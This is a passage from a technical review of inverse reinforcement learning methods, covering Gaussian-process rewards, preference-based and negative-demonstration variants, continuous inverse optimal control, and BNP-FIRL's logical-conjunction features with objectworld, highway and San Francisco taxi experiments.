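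Levine and colleagues suggest that GPIRL could use its variance to learn a "conservative" policy or to tell the demonstrator where more examples would help. But the variance that comes with the formula for the mean isn't enough for this, because it treats u and θ as exactly known and so measures only how far a state's features are from the inducing points. At an inducing point it is zero, even if the demonstrations are compatible with a wide range of rewards there. And some of the inducing points are random states that no demonstration visited, where the fitted reward depends heavily on the prior. The appendix on GP regression in *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) likewise states that GP variance represents uncertainty given the fitted assumptions and parameters.

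States far from every inducing point carry another risk. Their predicted reward returns to zero, which is not neutral because behaviour depends only on how rewards compare with each other. If the fitted rewards of familiar states were mostly negative, an agent using the mean would favour unfamiliar states. This is unlikely to matter much in objectworld or on the highway, since new environments contain the same kinds of objects at the same range of distances. It could matter for a robot that meets something absent from its training environment.

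An accurate measure of uncertainty would have to include the spread of plausible values for u and θ. MCMC could sample these values, but each proposal would require solving the soft Bellman equation again, and the sampler would have to move between the separate peaks that make the restarts necessary.

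## Gaussian-process rewards from preferences, bad demonstrations and continuous motion

GPIRL's likelihood, its model of how rewards lead to behaviour, requires solving the soft Bellman equation at every optimisation step. The Gaussian process prior would work with any other such model, and several research groups have kept the prior and changed the likelihood to suit different evidence.

### Choices as preferences

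Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, begin with a small MDP in which the observer knows the demonstrator's choice in every state. They put a Gaussian prior on the rewards r, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and assume that every choice is optimal. The likelihood is 1 if no other action would have been better and 0 otherwise. Once the policy π is known, the value of each action is a linear function of the rewards, so "no other action would have been better" is a set of linear inequalities, which Ng and Russell had already derived. The MAP estimate is the solution to

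minimise ½ (r − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ) subject to (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a,

where P_π and P_a are the transition matrices under the policy and under action a. (Qiao and Beling also put upper and lower bounds on the rewards.) This is a convex quadratic program, so it has no inferior local optima and needs no random restarts.

Suppose an agent can choose at each step which of two states, A or B, to be in next. The demonstrator always chooses A, so the inequalities reduce to r(A) ≥ r(B). If the prior mean is 1 for A and 0 for B, the estimate is the prior mean. If it is 0 for A and 1 for B, with equal variances and no covariance, the estimate is 0.5 for both, the nearest permitted point. The demonstrations only rule out rewards, and the estimate stays as close to the prior mean as the inequalities allow. A prior mean of zero therefore gives an estimate of zero everywhere, so the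 program is useful only if the observer starts with some idea of which states are good.

Qiao and Beling use a preference graph to handle incomplete or inconsistent observations. At each observed state, the top layer contains the actions the demonstrator took there and the bottom layer contains the rest. They assume the demonstrator prefers every top-layer action to every bottom-layer action, and is indifferent between actions within the top layer. If a driver at a junction sometimes turns left, sometimes goes straight on and never turns right, the graph has two preferences (left over right, straight over right) and one tie (left and straight).

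The probability of a preference for action a over action b is

P(a ≻ b) = Φ((Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each action's value. A tie contributes a factor proportional to exp(−½ (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))²), which is largest when the two values are equal. With σ = 1 and a gap of 1 between the values, the preference has a probability of 0.76, close to the 0.73 that the soft-optimal model gives.

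The graph does not record how often the demonstrator took each action. Turning left nine times and driving straight once produces the same graph as doing each five times, so one mistake counts as evidence that the mistaken action is as good as the usual one. The method also treats the comparisons at a state as independent. If five actions are equally good, the chance of seeing any particular one is 1/5, but the method assigns the four resulting preferences a joint probability of 1/16. It therefore counts each choice as stronger evidence against indifference than it is.

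Qiao and Beling's method is much easier to compute than GPIRL. It gives each action its own GP reward over states and uses the observed actions in place of the optimal policy. This makes the values linear in the rewards, and finding the most probable reward for given hyperparameters is a convex problem that Newton's method can solve.

They choose the hyperparameters by maximising the marginal likelihood, which averages the probability of the graphs over the prior on rewards. This avoids the collapse that forced Levine and colleagues to add a penalty on K⁻¹. Each preference or tie contributes a factor of at most 1, so the average can't exceed 1 however small the kernel's variance becomes. But the kernel has a single scale for all features, so, unlike GPIRL, this version can't learn to ignore irrelevant ones.

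In small tests on grids where the agent had to reach a goal square, Qiao and Beling compared their methods with Ng and Russell's linear method. All of them reproduced the policy when given all of it, but a new agent could find its policy faster from some of the learned rewards than from others. On a 30 × 30 grid, this took 35 seconds with the preference-graph reward, 64 with the quadratic program's and 75 with the linear one. Qiao and Beling suggest that their rewards give the agent more feedback on the way to the goal.

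One test provided only some of the trajectories and measured how often an agent using the learned reward reached the teacher's goal in 1,000 new problems. The preference-graph method did better than the linear one, especially with few observations, and its results varied less. In another test, an underpowered car had to reverse up one side of a valley to gain enough speed to climb the other. After seeing choices in 60 of 120 states, the method found a reward that got the car out about as quickly as the true reward.

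Reaching a goal is a weak test of a reward, since a reward can be badly wrong in most places and still lead to the goal. The linear method also lacks both the GP and the model of noisy choices, so the comparison can't show which of the two helped.

### Demonstrations of what to avoid

Good drivers rarely come close to leaving the road, so recordings of good driving contain little data from those situations. Avoiding a place suggests that it is bad, but under the soft-optimal model it is weak evidence of how bad. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between an action worth 1 and a bad one. The probability of choosing the better action is 0.982 if the bad one is worth −3 and 0.998 if it is worth −5. Ten such choices in a row are only about 1.2 times as likely in the second case. With so little evidence, the reward estimate depends mostly on the GP prior, which pulls it towards zero.

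Lee, Choi and Oh (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, add demonstrations from someone who pursues the opposite of the expert's reward. If two states are worth −3 and −5 to the expert, this demonstrator values them at 3 and 5 and picks the −5 state 88% of the time. Those choices are direct evidence of how the expert ranks the two states.

Each demonstrator has a proficiency l between −1 and +1, which the observer must supply. The expert has a proficiency of +1 and the fully negative demonstrator −1. The leveraged kernel multiplies GPIRL's kernel k(xᵢ,xⱼ) by a factor that depends on the difference in proficiency:

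k(xᵢ,lᵢ,xⱼ,lⱼ) = cos(π/2 · |lᵢ − lⱼ|) · k(xᵢ,xⱼ).

The cosine is 1 when proficiencies are equal, 0 when they differ by 1 and −1 when they differ by 2. So if a negative demonstrator heads for a certain kind of state, the kernel lowers the expert's reward there and, to a lesser extent, in states with similar features. The rest of the objective is the same as in GPIRL, with one likelihood term for each demonstration and the same penalties.

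The inducing points represent the expert's reward, and this makes the model simpler than it looks. Applying GPIRL's formula for the mean with the leveraged kernel gives a demonstrator of proficiency l the reward

r_l(s) = cos(π/2 · (1 − l)) · r(s).

A state with reward −2 for the expert has reward −1.41 at proficiency 0.5, 0 at proficiency 0 and +2 at proficiency −1. Since the reward's scale sets the confidence of a soft-optimal demonstrator, someone with proficiency 0.5 has the expert's goals but makes more mistakes, and someone with proficiency 0 acts at random. The cosine acts as a known, possibly negative, confidence for each demonstrator. This multiplier doesn't require a GP and would also work with a linear reward.

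Lee and colleagues tested the method on the 32 × 32 objectworld with two colours, using rewards of 1, −2 and 0. They replaced 10%, 30% or 50% of the expert's demonstrations with negative ones, keeping the total the same. The table shows the average EVD over eight runs for different numbers of demonstrations.

| Method | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPIRL, expert only | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
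| Leveraged, 10% negative | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Leveraged, 30% negative | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Leveraged, 50% negative | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

With 10% or 30% negative demonstrations, the method beat GPIRL at every demonstration-set size up to 320. The improvement is small compared with the gap between either method and linear MaxEnt, whose EVD never fell below 13. It is also hard to distinguish from noise. With 50% negative demonstrations, the loss rises from 0.17 to 0.43 when the number of demonstrations doubles from 40 to 80, which is very unlikely to be a real effect. Negative demonstrations helped a linear margin-based method much more. With 20 demonstrations, its loss fell from 34.2 to 14.1 when half of them were negative.

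EVD may understate what negative demonstrations contribute, because misjudging how bad a region is doesn't raise the EVD of a policy that avoids the region entirely. Such errors would matter more if an agent had to choose between two bad options, such as hitting a kerb or another car.

It is less clear where negative demonstrations would come from outside a simulation. Lee and colleagues distinguish them from failed attempts, which may include plenty of good behaviour before the failure. A driver who crashes at the end of an otherwise careful trip, for example, is not minimising the expert's reward. Oh's lecture slides, *Gaussian Process Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of "do's and don'ts" for driving a simulated vehicle round a track, where bad driving is easy to record. But people asked to show what not to do will probably act out a few typical errors, and the model would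 treat these as a sustained effort to do as badly as possible.

### Continuous motion

A robot arm with eight joints has eight angles and eight velocities, so its state has 16 dimensions. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 10¹⁶ states, far too many to solve the soft Bellman equation over. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) avoids solving the equation by considering only the neighbourhood of each demonstration.

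They consider tasks of a fixed length in which the initial state x₀ and the actions fully determine the path. Let a be the whole sequence of actions and R(a) the total reward along the resulting path. The MaxEnt model gives

P(a|x₀) = exp(R(a)) / ∫ exp(R(ã)) dã,

where the integral covers every possible sequence of actions ã. This integral is the obstacle. Levine and Koltun replace R with a quadratic approximation around the demonstrated actions, which turns the integral into a Gaussian one with a known answer. The log likelihood becomes

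½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π,

where g is the gradient of the total reward with respect to the actions, H is the matrix of its second derivatives and d is the number of action variables. The first term is zero when the demonstration lies exactly at a peak of the total reward and negative otherwise. The second is larger when the peak is steeper.

For a single action a, the reward −½c(a − m)² peaks at m, and c sets how steep the peak is. If the demonstrator chose a = 1, the log likelihood is −0.23 for a steep peak at that action (m = 1, c = 4), −0.92 for a gentler peak there (m = 1, c = 1) and −2.23 for a steep peak in the wrong place (m = 0, c = 4). A constant reward has no curvature, so the second term of the log likelihood is the logarithm of zero and that reward is ruled out.

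The approximation assumes that no small change to the actions would have improved the path much, but allows for a much better path elsewhere. Levine and Koltun's example is a driver who takes every turn perfectly on a needlessly long route. Suppose another route has a total reward higher by 2, and reward falls off around both routes in a similar way. Under the exact model, the driver would have taken the long route only 12% of the time, so learning would push down the reward along the better route. The approximate likelihood ignores the other route. This protects the method from a demonstrator's poor planning, but it also discards information when the demonstrator has rejected the alternatives for good reason.

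Evaluating the likelihood exactly takes time cubic in the length of the path and the number of action dimensions. If the method also linearizes the dynamics near the demonstration, the time is linear in path length. The log determinant exists only if every demonstration is on a reward peak when optimization begins, so Levine and Koltun add an artificial reward term that makes this true and gradually reduce its weight to zero. The features must also be differentiable, so thresholds such as "within 3 cells of a red object" are unsuitable.

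The reward can be a weighted sum of features or a GP. The GP version uses GPIRL's formula for the mean and its hyperparameter penalties, and places inducing points along the demonstrated paths. A designer can also add linear features to it. Levine and Koltun compared the two versions on robot-arm and navigation tasks whose reward had a central peak surrounded by four pits, plus a penalty for large actions.

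Both the GP and linear versions learned the navigation task when the features were a grid of 25 Gaussian bumps, from which a weighted sum could reproduce the true reward, but the linear version needed fewer examples. Only the GP version learned the reward for a two-link arm when the only features were the coordinates of its tip. This supports Levine and colleagues' expectation that a linear reward is at least as good when the designer has already found the right features. Because the more flexible GP needs more data, it is worth using only when the features are crude.

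Both versions also worked with navigation examples that were only locally optimal, whereas the original MaxEnt method failed to find the correct policy no matter how many examples it received. As the number of links in an arm increased to eight, the two versions' processing time grew moderately and reward quality hardly changed. Grid-based MaxEnt was impractical for arms with more than two links.

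Levine and Koltun applied only the GP version to human driving. Drivers in a continuous simulator supplied sixteen 13-second examples of each of three styles (aggressive, evasive and tailgating). There was no true reward to compare against, so they compared statistics of the learned driving with those of human driving that the method had not seen. The aggressive style matched closely in speed (158.1 against 158.2 km/h), but the learned tailgater averaged 97.5 km/h against the human's 115.3. The learned rewards were high in front of other cars for the aggressive style and behind them for the tailgater. This is convincing evidence that the method captured what distinguished the styles. It is weaker evidence on whether a GP was necessary, because the test did not include a linear reward.

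Later work applied the same kind of reward to physical robots. *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* models a user's preferred arm movements with a GP reward over the position and velocity of the robot's hand, and combines this reward with brain signals that occur when a person notices an error.

All these methods learn one agent's reward at a time, which is a strong limitation when people react to each other. *Modeling Motorcyclist–Pedestrian Near Misses* used recorded conflicts from Shanghai to compare a single-agent GP model with a multi-agent model trained by adversarial IRL. The multi-agent model predicted paths and evasive actions better, but the two models also differ in their learning method, so this is not clear evidence against GP rewards.

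### Preferences between outcomes

Recent GP reward models often learn from people's comparisons instead of their actions. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) consider assistive devices such as exoskeletons. The wearer tries a controller setting, the system measures outcomes such as energy use, and the wearer says whether the result was better than the previous one. A GP prior covers the reward of each combination of outcomes φ, and the probability that the wearer prefers φ₁ to φ₂ is

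1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(φ₁) − r(φ₂)))),

where β here is the sharpness of the choice, which the method also learns. This is the soft-optimal model for a single choice between two options. Nobody has to plan ahead, so the likelihood needs two reward values and no Bellman equation. That makes it cheap to keep an approximate posterior over rewards, which GPIRL discards.

Park and Collins use this posterior to decide what to ask next. A separate model predicts the outcomes of untested settings, and the system picks the setting expected to resolve the most uncertainty about close preferences. In tests on 30 simulated users with eight outcomes each, the system needed 413 comparisons to predict 90% of unseen preferences correctly, compared with 563 for a standard information-based rule and 958 for random questions. With a linear reward, accuracy levelled off below 90%.

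The default simulated users had rewards drawn from a GP, which favours the GP model. Park and Collins checked this by drawing users' rewards from polynomials, neural networks and a rougher GP. After 1,000 comparisons, the average error was between 6.4% and 7.7% for these users, compared with 6.9% for the original ones, so the method doesn't need users' rewards to match the prior exactly. Leaving out an outcome that users cared about hurt performance far more than adding an irrelevant one.

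A GP suits this problem because the trade-offs between outcomes are unknown, each user supplies little data, and the choice of questions depends on a measure of uncertainty. It is less clear whether the method is practical. Park and Collins assume that each comparison takes two minutes, so 413 comparisons would take nearly 14 hours per person, although about 50 were enough when the pairs differed more clearly in reward. They have not yet tried the method on people.

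Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, used a preference-based GP to help tune the stiffness, damping, prediction time and release force of a real robot that hands objects to people as they walk. Their likelihood has the same form as Qiao and Beling's, with the utility of a whole setting in place of Q. Users found these handovers faster and more comfortable than handovers to a stationary person, but that comparison doesn't isolate the GP's effect from the rest of the system. The learned utility is defined over one robot's settings, whereas a reward over outcomes, as in Park and Collins's method, could in principle carry over to a new device.

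## Building reward features from logical conjunctions (BNP-FIRL)

A Gaussian process represents the learned reward by its values at inducing points and a set of kernel hyperparameters. These numbers are enough to compute the reward of any state, but the underlying rule is hard to infer from them. An alternative is to keep the reward as a weighted sum of features and search for the missing features, such as "near A and near B", among logical conjunctions of simpler ones.

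### FIRL and its optimal demonstrator

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) took this approach in FIRL. The designer supplies a large collection of atomic features, and FIRL returns a reward and the conjunctions of those features that the reward uses. The reward can be applied to any new environment in which the atomic features are defined.

As *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes, FIRL starts with an empty set of features. It then alternates between two steps:

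1. Fit a reward. Among the rewards under which the recorded actions are optimal, FIRL finds the one closest to what the current features can express. This is a quadratic program.
2. Build features. FIRL grows a regression tree that splits the states by their atomic features, so that states in the same leaf have similar fitted rewards. The path to each leaf is a conjunction, and these conjunctions become the new features.

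In the example with colours A and B, the tree would first split on "near A" and then split the states near A on "near B". This gives three leaves ("A and B", "A and not B", "not A"), each with its own reward, which is enough to represent the true reward.

Every state falls into exactly one leaf of the tree, so FIRL's features never overlap. This is wasteful when several properties contribute to the reward separately. If five yes-or-no properties each add a fixed amount, a weighted sum needs five features, but a tree needs 2⁵ = 32 leaves.

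Levine and colleagues say noisy demonstrations are the likely reason for FIRL's weaker scores on objectworld. Suppose a demonstrator once steps towards a lone A by mistake. In the fitting step, FIRL has to find a reward that makes this move optimal, perhaps by giving the next cell a small reward. That cell is ordinary, but with a hundred or more distance features, some conjunction will separate it from its neighbours (say, within 7 cells of one colour and not within 4 of another). The tree can therefore add a leaf to fit the mistake, and on a new grid the same conjunction will pick out unrelated cells.

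FIRL does much better when the demonstrator is optimal. On a simulated highway, Levine and colleagues compared it with several margin-based methods on a driver who went fast but avoided speeding in the right lane. FIRL's policy averaged a speed of 2.31, against the driver's 2.41, while a linear method's averaged only 1.07. MMPBoost, which also builds new features but can't discard irrelevant ones, was just as slow. Starting MMPBoost with only a relevant speed feature raised its average speed to 2.41, but its policy sometimes sped in the right lane. These differences barely show in the percentage of actions each method mispredicted, which was 22.9% for FIRL, 24.1% for MMPBoost with the speed feature and 27.0% for the linear method.

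According to *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the FIRL method from *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is also unsuitable for continuous state spaces, depends on hand-made component features, and works only if conjunctions can express the reward.

### How BNP-FIRL writes a feature

Choi and Kim's 2013 method, BNP-FIRL (some later papers write NPB-FIRL), keeps the conjunctions but replaces the tree with an Indian buffet process (IBP) prior. It also replaces the requirement that every action be optimal with the BIRL likelihood, so a mistake only makes a reward less probable. With M atomic features and K composite features, three binary objects define the conjunctions:

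- x has one entry for each atomic feature. If xₘ = 0, atomic feature m drops out of every conjunction.
- Z has a row for each atomic feature and a column for each composite feature. Zₘₖ = 1 puts atomic feature m into composite feature k.
- U has the same shape as Z. Uₘₖ = 1 means that atomic feature m appears in composite feature k as it is, and Uₘₖ = 0 means that it appears negated.

Composite feature k is the conjunction of all the atomic features with xₘ = 1 and Zₘₖ = 1, each negated or not according to U. Evaluating the K conjunctions in every state gives a matrix Φ of zeros and ones, with a row for each state, and the reward is

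r = Φw,

where w lists the K weights. The following table encodes the reward from the A-and-B example, with an irrelevant third colour C.

| Atomic feature | x | Z (φ₁, φ₂) | U (φ₁, φ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near A | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Near B | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Near C | 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Here φ₁ is "near A and near B" and φ₂ is "near A and not near B". With weights of 1 and −2, a state near A but not B has φ₁ = 0 and φ₂ = 1, so its reward is −2. Z also includes C in φ₂, but x removes it. If x were 1 for C, the penalty would apply only to states that are also near C.

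### What the prior expects

Z has an IBP prior with parameter α, and each entry of U is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each entry of x is 1 with an unknown probability κ, which has a Beta(β₁, β₂) prior chosen to favour few atomic features. The weights are independent draws from a prior the user picks.

Under the IBP, atomic feature number i adds α/i new composite features on average, so the expected total is

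α (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M).

An objectworld with 4 colours and 32 distances has 128 atomic features. At α = 1, the expected number of composite features is about 5.4. Doubling the number of distances gives 256 atomic features but raises the expected number of composites only to 6.1. A designer can therefore supply many more atomic features without greatly increasing the reward's expected complexity under the prior.

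The IBP on its own would make the conjunctions far too long. Each atomic feature joins α composite features on average, so at α = 1 the matrix Z has about 128 ones, or around 24 for each composite feature. Hardly any state would satisfy 24 conditions at once, and many such conjunctions would be contradictory (within 3 cells of A but not within 5, for example). The vector x shortens the conjunctions by limiting which atomic features they can use. If it allows about 4% of the atomic features, the average conjunction has just one condition. So α controls the number of composite features, and β₁ and β₂ control how many atomic features they can use in total.

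### One sweep of the sampler

The posterior covers x, Z, U and w together, and Choi and Kim sample from it by MCMC. In one sweep, the sampler does the following:

1. Redraw each xₘ. The odds that it is 1 are the likelihood of the actions with xₘ = 1 divided by the likelihood with xₘ = 0, times the prior odds (β₁ + n) / (β₂ + M − n), where n is the number of other atomic features in play.
2. Redraw each entry of U. Its prior is even, so only the likelihoods matter.
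3. For each atomic feature m, redraw its membership of every composite feature that has at least one other member. If the composite feature has n other members, the prior odds of joining are n / (M − n).
4. After redrawing row m of Z, propose new composite features. Their number comes from a Poisson distribution with mean α/M, and it is usually zero. Each new one contains only atomic feature m, with a random choice of negation and a weight drawn from the prior. Accept the proposal with probability min(1, ρ), where ρ is the likelihood with the new features divided by the likelihood without them.
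5. For each weight, propose a nearby value drawn from a normal distribution centred on the current one. Accept it by the same kind of rule, with the ratio of the prior densities as an extra factor in ρ.

Suppose β₁ = β₂ = 1 and 4 of the other 127 atomic features are in use. The prior odds of using one more are 5 to 125, so adding it must make the demonstrations 25 times as probable for it to have an even chance of inclusion. A feature that matters can meet this requirement fairly easily, since it could affect hundreds of recorded actions, but most features that explain only a mistake or two are kept out.

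For the acceptance rule in step 4, suppose a new feature lowers the log likelihood by 2. The sampler then accepts it with probability exp(−2) ≈ 0.14. If the feature raises the log likelihood, the sampler always accepts it. The prior doesn't appear in this ratio because the proposal already comes from the prior. (Choi and Kim's text gives the Poisson mean as α/m, where m is the atomic feature's place in the list, but their algorithm has α/M. The algorithm must be right, because the order of the atomic features is arbitrary, and the prior for new features is the same as if feature m had arrived last.)

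New composite features start with a single condition and gain others in step 3. This works well for the A-and-B reward, since a penalty for being near A already explains some of the behaviour and "not near B" can be added later. It would work badly for a reward in which no condition helps until several others are present. The published steps also have no way to delete a composite feature, because step 3 never removes its last condition. IBP samplers usually avoid this problem by letting each proposal replace the columns that only row m uses, and Choi and Kim's code may well do the same.

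Every new likelihood requires solving the MDP again for Q⋆, so a sweep is much more expensive than the short list of steps suggests.

After sampling, Choi and Kim average the reward over the samples and use this posterior mean to choose actions. They can't average the composite features because their number varies between samples, so they report the features of the most probable sample. The samples could also show how uncertain each state's reward is, which GPIRL's single estimate can't do, but Choi and Kim did not test this.

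### Objectworld and the highway

In the objectworld tests, Choi and Kim recorded paths of 20 steps on 32 × 32 grids, varying the number of paths and the number of colours. They ran every test once with an optimal demonstrator and once with a demonstrator who took a random action 20% of the time.

With the optimal demonstrator, BNP-FIRL had a lower EVD than FIRL and about the same EVD as GPIRL. With the noisy demonstrator, it did better than both. The table shows the four composite features it learned in one test, where c₁ and c₂ are the colours that matter and c₃ is a distractor.

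| Weight | Composite feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | within 3 of c₁ and within 2 of c₂ |
| −11.53 | within 3 of c₁ and not within 2 of c₂ |
| −7.29 | within 3 of c₁, not within 2 of c₂ and within 9 of c₃ |
| 0.51 | not within 9 of c₃ |

The features with weights 8.61 and −11.53 are the two that define the true reward. The other two are redundant because c₃ does not affect the true reward. For states within 9 cells of c₃, the weights add up to 8.61 near both relevant colours, −18.82 near c₁ alone and 0 elsewhere. These sums are close to nine times the true rewards of 1, −2 and 0, and scaling by nine does not change the optimal policy. Farther from c₃, the penalty shrinks to −11.02. The learned reward still ranks the states correctly there, but an agent would be slightly too willing to cross the bad region.

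Switching off "within 9 of c₃" in x would fix almost everything. The feature with weight −7.29 would become a copy of the one with weight −11.53, making the penalty −18.82 everywhere, and the feature with weight 0.51 would have no conditions left. The prior on x favours this simpler reward, so the demonstrations on that grid presumably happened to favour the extra condition. A person who knew that c₃ was irrelevant could spot the problem in the table and correct it by hand.

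FIRL used 21 features on the same task. Choi and Kim attribute its worse performance mainly to the rule that each state can have only one composite feature. That can't be the whole explanation, because a tree with three leaves can represent the true reward, and one with six can represent the version BNP-FIRL learned, including its redundant conditions. Most of FIRL's 21 features must come from splits that the reward did not need. An explicit prior against unnecessary conditions seems at least as important as allowing features to overlap.

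Choi and Kim suggest that BNP-FIRL beat GPIRL on noisy demonstrations because its likelihood is particularly robust to noise. This is possible, but they did not test the likelihood's effect separately. BNP-FIRL also differs from GPIRL in averaging over samples, and its prior can express the true reward exactly with two features. Running a GP prior with the BIRL likelihood would have separated these explanations. The demonstrator also matters, because Levine and colleagues sampled their noisy paths from the MaxEnt model that GPIRL assumes, whereas Choi and Kim's demonstrator was as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a trivial one, a pattern that neither likelihood models.

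In their highway experiment, Choi and Kim used 31 atomic features: 4 speeds, 3 lanes and 24 distances to other vehicles. The driver followed the same rule about police vehicles as in GPIRL's main highway test, but always acted optimally. BNP-FIRL again did better than FIRL but slightly worse than GPIRL. The reward maps learned by BNP-FIRL and GPIRL look very similar to the true one, while FIRL's looks quite different.

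### Taxi drivers in San Francisco

Choi and Kim's last experiment used GPS records of 500 real trips by 10 San Francisco taxis, covering 1,137 miles in all. They matched the records to a map of 20,531 road segments. Each segment is a state, and the actions are the possible turns at intersections. Every trip has its own destination and therefore its own MDP, but all the trips share the same composite features and weights. All weights are negative, so each step has a negative reward until the taxi arrives.

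The atomic features described the road's type, speed limit and number of lanes, whether it was one-way, and the angle of the turn. Choi and Kim tested each method on trips it had not learned from and measured how many turns were correct and what share of the distance was on the correct roads.

| Method | Correct turns (%) | Correct route (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06 | 32.91 |
| Weights from feature counts | 83.79 | 43.42 |
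| MaxEnt IRL | 80.27 | 42.80 |
| MAP-BIRL | 84.97 | 46.87 |
| BNP-FIRL, most probable sample | 86.22 | 48.42 |
| BNP-FIRL, posterior mean | 86.28 | 48.70 |

MAP-BIRL, Choi and Kim's earlier method, uses gradient ascent to find the most probable weights under the BIRL likelihood. Like MaxEnt IRL, it used a weighted sum of all the atomic features, so it is the best comparison for judging the conjunctions, which added only 1.3 percentage points on turns and 1.8 on routes. If the two methods' errors are independent, the gain on turns is about 2.2 times its standard error and the gain on routes about 1.6 times. The gain on turns is therefore probably real but small, while the gain on routes could be due to chance. The gap between MAP-BIRL and MaxEnt IRL on turns is 4.7 points, although both have linear rewards.

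A simple heuristic, which sets the weights by counting how often the drivers used each feature, also beat MaxEnt IRL and came within 2.5 points of BNP-FIRL on turns. Averaging over the posterior gave almost the same results as using the most probable sample. So most of the predictive accuracy possible with these features doesn't require conjunctions or a full posterior. But small differences in accuracy can come with larger differences in behaviour, as they did in FIRL's highway test.

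Choi and Kim did not run GPIRL or FIRL, because neither was easy to adapt to many MDPs with a shared reward. The study therefore supports BNP-FIRL over linear rewards but not over other nonlinear ones.

### Reading the drivers' preferences

BNP-FIRL summarised the drivers' preferences in nine features.

| Weight | Composite feature |
|---|---|
| −2.40 | hard left turn |
| −1.98 | highway, not secondary street, not below 20 mph, not soft right, not straight |
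| −1.38 | above 40 mph |
| −0.41 | not highway, not one-way |
| −0.27 | highway |
| −0.24 | not straight |
| −0.21 | not below 20 mph, not two lanes, not one-way |
| −0.12 | 20–30 mph |
| −0.11 | primary street |

The drivers avoided hard left turns, and on a highway they avoided every turn except the soft right that leads to an exit. Choi and Kim also conclude that the drivers preferred primary streets and 20–30 mph roads to highways and roads with limits above 40 mph. They attribute this to the short trips, which averaged 2.27 miles.

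The weights are hard to interpret individually because several features can apply to the same road, and their weights must be added. Going straight on a one-way highway with a limit above 40 mph has a penalty of 1.38 + 0.27 = 1.65. On a two-way, two-lane primary street with a 20–30 mph limit, the penalty is 0.41 + 0.12 + 0.11 = 0.64, so the drivers do seem to prefer the street. But on a one-way highway with a limit of 30–40 mph, the penalty is only 0.27, less than on the street. The highway penalty is thus mostly a penalty for high speed limits.

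The large penalty on fast roads may not reflect a dislike of speed. Choi and Kim's listed features do not include segment length, and fast roads often have longer stretches between intersections. If the penalty for each segment is the same whatever its length, a large penalty on fast roads could partly stand in for distance. A readable reward makes this problem easier to notice than it would be with a GP, and someone can then check it by adding length as a feature.

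BNP-FIRL assumes that the designer supplies every relevant atomic feature, which Choi and Kim call a small assumption. It is small for objectworld, where the designer of the experiment knows the reward, but large for taxi drivers, who may also care about traffic, the time of day or where they are likely to find the next passenger. GPIRL also depends on its list of features, but it can take distances as continuous numbers and learn where the reward changes, whereas BNP-FIRL needs the thresholds in advance. The objectworld list included both "within 3 of c₁" and "within 2 of c₂". If it had contained only thresholds at multiples of 5, no conjunction could have expressed the reward.

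Some rules are also awkward to express as conjunctions, even with the right atomic features. For example, "exactly four of these nine cells are blue" requires 126 conjunctions of nine conditions each. BNP-FIRL later failed on Binaryworld, a benchmark with a reward of this kind.

### Later searches for readable rewards

Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, try to avoid designed atomic features in continuous tasks. Their candidate features are the state variables and products of up to three of them, which gives 1,139 candidates for a robot whose state has 17 numbers. They estimate the probability of each demonstrated trajectory, keep the candidates that correlate best with its log probability, and fit the weights by MaxEnt IRL.

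On four simulated walking robots, the learned rewards had between 10 and 20 features, compared with 609 parameters for a neural-network reward. On one of the robots, Walker2d, a policy trained on the learned reward scored 3,108 under the true reward, compared with 1,856 for a policy trained with AIRL, a neural-network method, 1,157 for one trained with a weighted sum of the raw state variables, and 4,242 for the demonstrator. The advantage over AIRL was much smaller on HalfCheetah, another of the robots (5,514 against 5,264).

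Baimukashev and colleagues also edited a learned reward by hand. By changing one weight, they raised HalfCheetah's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17 or lowered it to 0.09, as intended, although speeds within each setting varied by more than these changes.

Their selection step relies on correlation with a trajectory's probability, so it may pick out features of the dynamics. A trajectory can be common because the robot's mechanics make it easy, whatever the reward. BNP-FIRL avoids this problem by solving the MDP to check whether each feature explains the actions, which is slower but separates the effects of the reward from those of the dynamics.

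More recent methods use large language models (LLMs) to supply the features. In *ELEMENTAL* (2024), a vision-language model helps design reward features for robots, and IRL fits their weights to demonstrations. The paper reports a 42.3% gain in task success over earlier work. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses an LLM for a purpose much like that of x. The LLM reads a demonstration and an instruction and marks which parts of the state matter, and training then penalises the reward model for responding to the rest.

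*GRACE* (2025) goes further and infers the whole reward as Python code. An LLM proposes programs after examining expert demonstrations, and an evolutionary search refines them. *GRACE* reports accurate rewards that generalise to held-out data. Code can count, compare and loop, so it can easily express rules that would take hundreds of conjunctions. But the prior now comes from the LLM's training text, and nobody can calculate the prior odds of an extra condition as they can with the IBP. An LLM might also reproduce the reward of a well-known benchmark instead of inferring it from the demonstrations.

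The readability of such rewards is also debatable. *GRACE* describes its programs as inherently interpretable because they are executable code. But *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) says that Eureka, an earlier system in which an LLM writes reward functions from task descriptions, lacks interpretability and compositional structure. A long program with many interacting terms is hard to interpret in the same way as the nine taxi features, where the meaning of each weight depends on which other weights apply.

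## Grouping demonstrations by an unknown number of reward functions (DPM-BIRL)

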